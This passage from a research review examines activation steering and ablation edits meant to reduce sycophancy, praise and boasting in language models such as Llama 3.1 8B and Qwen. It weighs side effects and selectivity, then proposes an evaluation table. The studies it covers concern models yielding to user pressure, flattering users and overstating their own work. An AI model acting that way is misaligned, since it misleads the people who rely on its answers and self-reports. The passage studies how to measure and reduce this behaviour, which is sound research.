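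The evidence is weaker than those counts suggest. The test set had only 120 questions, and Llama 3.1 8B's percentages are consistent with 53 correct first answers and 67 incorrect ones. Its best setting lowered yielding by 9.4 points, or five questions, and raised updating by 4.5 and 1.5 points, or three questions and one. The researchers also rescaled every vector to the same length. At a cosine of 0.6, an orthogonalised vector of full length has only 80% of the original's effect on yielding, so some of the gain in selectivity may come from using a weaker edit.

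### When one kind of "good" affects another

Side effects can also appear in behaviour that seems unrelated to the trait. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) studied whether models confuse moral goodness with good grammar and high prices. They wrote sentences in which these qualities varied independently. The correlation between morality and grammar ratings was 0.05 for people and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. The model rated the grammar of two sentences, both grammatical, on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave −3.77 to one about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water.

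Ordinary ablation of the moral direction did not work reliably, so the researchers subtracted the projection twice, which reverses the component instead of removing it. Qwen's moral ratings became less accurate, as intended, but its ratings of grammar and price became more accurate. The correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Moral content had apparently been interfering with the other judgements.

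These changes were improvements, but they still show that the edit was not selective. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, did not change, so a study that used only those controls would have found no side effects. Praise also expresses a judgement that something is good, so an edit that suppresses praise might change the grades a model gives to essays without affecting its score on a knowledge test.

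Reasoning tests are also a poor way to check whether an edit has changed how a model treats people. When Siu and colleagues edited refusal, hallucination or bias, reasoning scores typically changed by less than 2 percentage points. Scores for social behaviours, including sycophancy, and for moral and political judgements changed by more than 10 points on Llama 3.1 8B and by about 5 on the other two models.

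### Can better edits be more selective?

Defenders of these methods can reply that many side effects come from crude edits, and that using better data, editing later layers or applying weaker edits would reduce them.

The case for better data is the strongest. Vennemeyer and colleagues used carefully controlled examples and found nearly perpendicular directions for praise and agreement. Ma and colleagues also trained models to resist pressure and accept evidence together. On the fact-checking task where Llama 3.1 8B's updating had fallen sharply, this joint training reduced yielding by 26.4 points and increased updating by 0.9 and 9.7 points, so the earlier loss was avoidable. But joint training failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that vectors worked better when the differences between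 individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions and the two groups separated clearly. Both properties can be checked before steering, but they predict whether an edit will change the target, not whether it will leave everything else unchanged.

Some behaviours are easier to separate in later layers, such as false and genuine agreement in Qwen3 30B. But Ma and colleagues found that yielding and updating overlapped throughout most of the network. A favourable angle between two directions also doesn't guarantee that steering one behaviour will leave the other unchanged. Raj found that the cosine between the directions only modestly predicted the size of this side effect.

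Weaker edits do less damage but may also change the behaviour less. Raj chose a layer for each behaviour, then the edit strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three tests of knowledge and reasoning within a set limit. Raj then kept these choices fixed and repeated the tests on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5% of the edits still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. The share was 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with a limit of 5.

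The low figure for the strictest budget may partly reflect statistical noise. An edit passed only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval was within the budget. If an edit changed 3% of the answers on one test of 1,172 questions but left the score unchanged, the lower end would still be about 1 point below zero. But some edits that passed harmed abilities that the three tests didn't measure.

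Siu and colleagues normally rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary requests too much. Removing this limit often more than doubled the side effects. Applying the edit only to prompts that resembled the target behaviour usually reduced side effects without making the edit less effective. This worked poorly for bias because ordinary requests also triggered the edit. An edit that suppresses praise could have the same problem, since almost any request can prompt a compliment.

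### What a convincing test would measure

A test of an edit meant to reduce praise or boasting should start with the model's ordinary replies, not ones it wrote when told to flatter or boast. It should compare ACE with activation addition, directional ablation, a simple instruction, and several random directions. Each method should run at a strength that reduces the trait by the same amount, so that the comparison of side effects is fair. As in Raj's procedure, researchers should fix every setting before the final test.

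| What to establish | Praise | Boasting |
|---|---|---|
| The direction predicts the trait | AUROC for excessive versus deserved praise, on new users and topics, against shuffled labels | AUROC for self-praise versus factual reports of work done, against shuffled labels |
| The edit reduces the trait | Excess praise, as rated by people who don't know which replies are edited | Self-praise, rated in the same way |
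| The edit does not overshoot | Coldness, and loss of deserved encouragement | Apologies for correct work, and denial of real abilities |
| Suitable uses survive | Wedding toasts and letters of recommendation | Frank answers about what the model does well |
| Judgement survives | Grades for essays of known quality | Stated confidence compared with actual accuracy |
| Agreement and updating survive | Agreement with true and false claims, and correction after good evidence | The same tests |
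| General ability survives | Knowledge, mathematics, coherence and long conversations | The same tests |

Praise needs to be rated separately from politeness and cheerfulness. When Bohacek and colleagues had a model make replies more and more sycophantic, flattery and positive sentiment both rose sharply, but politeness was highest in the neutral replies. An edit that removed politeness could look like a success if the judge mistook politeness for praise.

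*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing a steering vector with a direct change to the probabilities of the answer labels, and testing the vector on tasks the model already gets right at least 95% of the time. If accuracy on those tasks collapses, the edit is probably just pushing the model towards one label. For praise, the equivalent would be to compare ACE with making words such as "brilliant" and "great" less likely. If that works as well as ACE, the edit may be changing vocabulary more than attitude. On multiple-choice tests, researchers can also measure any push towards one letter, as Yang and colleagues did.

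The grading also needs checking. Aamir and Bin Adil found that searching replies for the correct answer underestimated capitulation by 18 points in Qwen and 24 in Llama, because a reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains the correct answer, "Mars". Their automated judge at first recorded no incorrect answers, because the code looked for "CORRECT" and found it inside "INCORRECT".

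The test should cover several models and several kinds of situation. Qwen gave in more often to simple doubt than to an emotional appeal, and Llama did the reverse, so an edit that works against one kind of pressure in one model may not work against another kind or in another model. The tests for side effects also need enough questions to detect a loss. If an edit changes one answer in ten, with as many gains as losses, ruling out a 5-point decline in updating requires more than 150 questions that the model initially got wrong.
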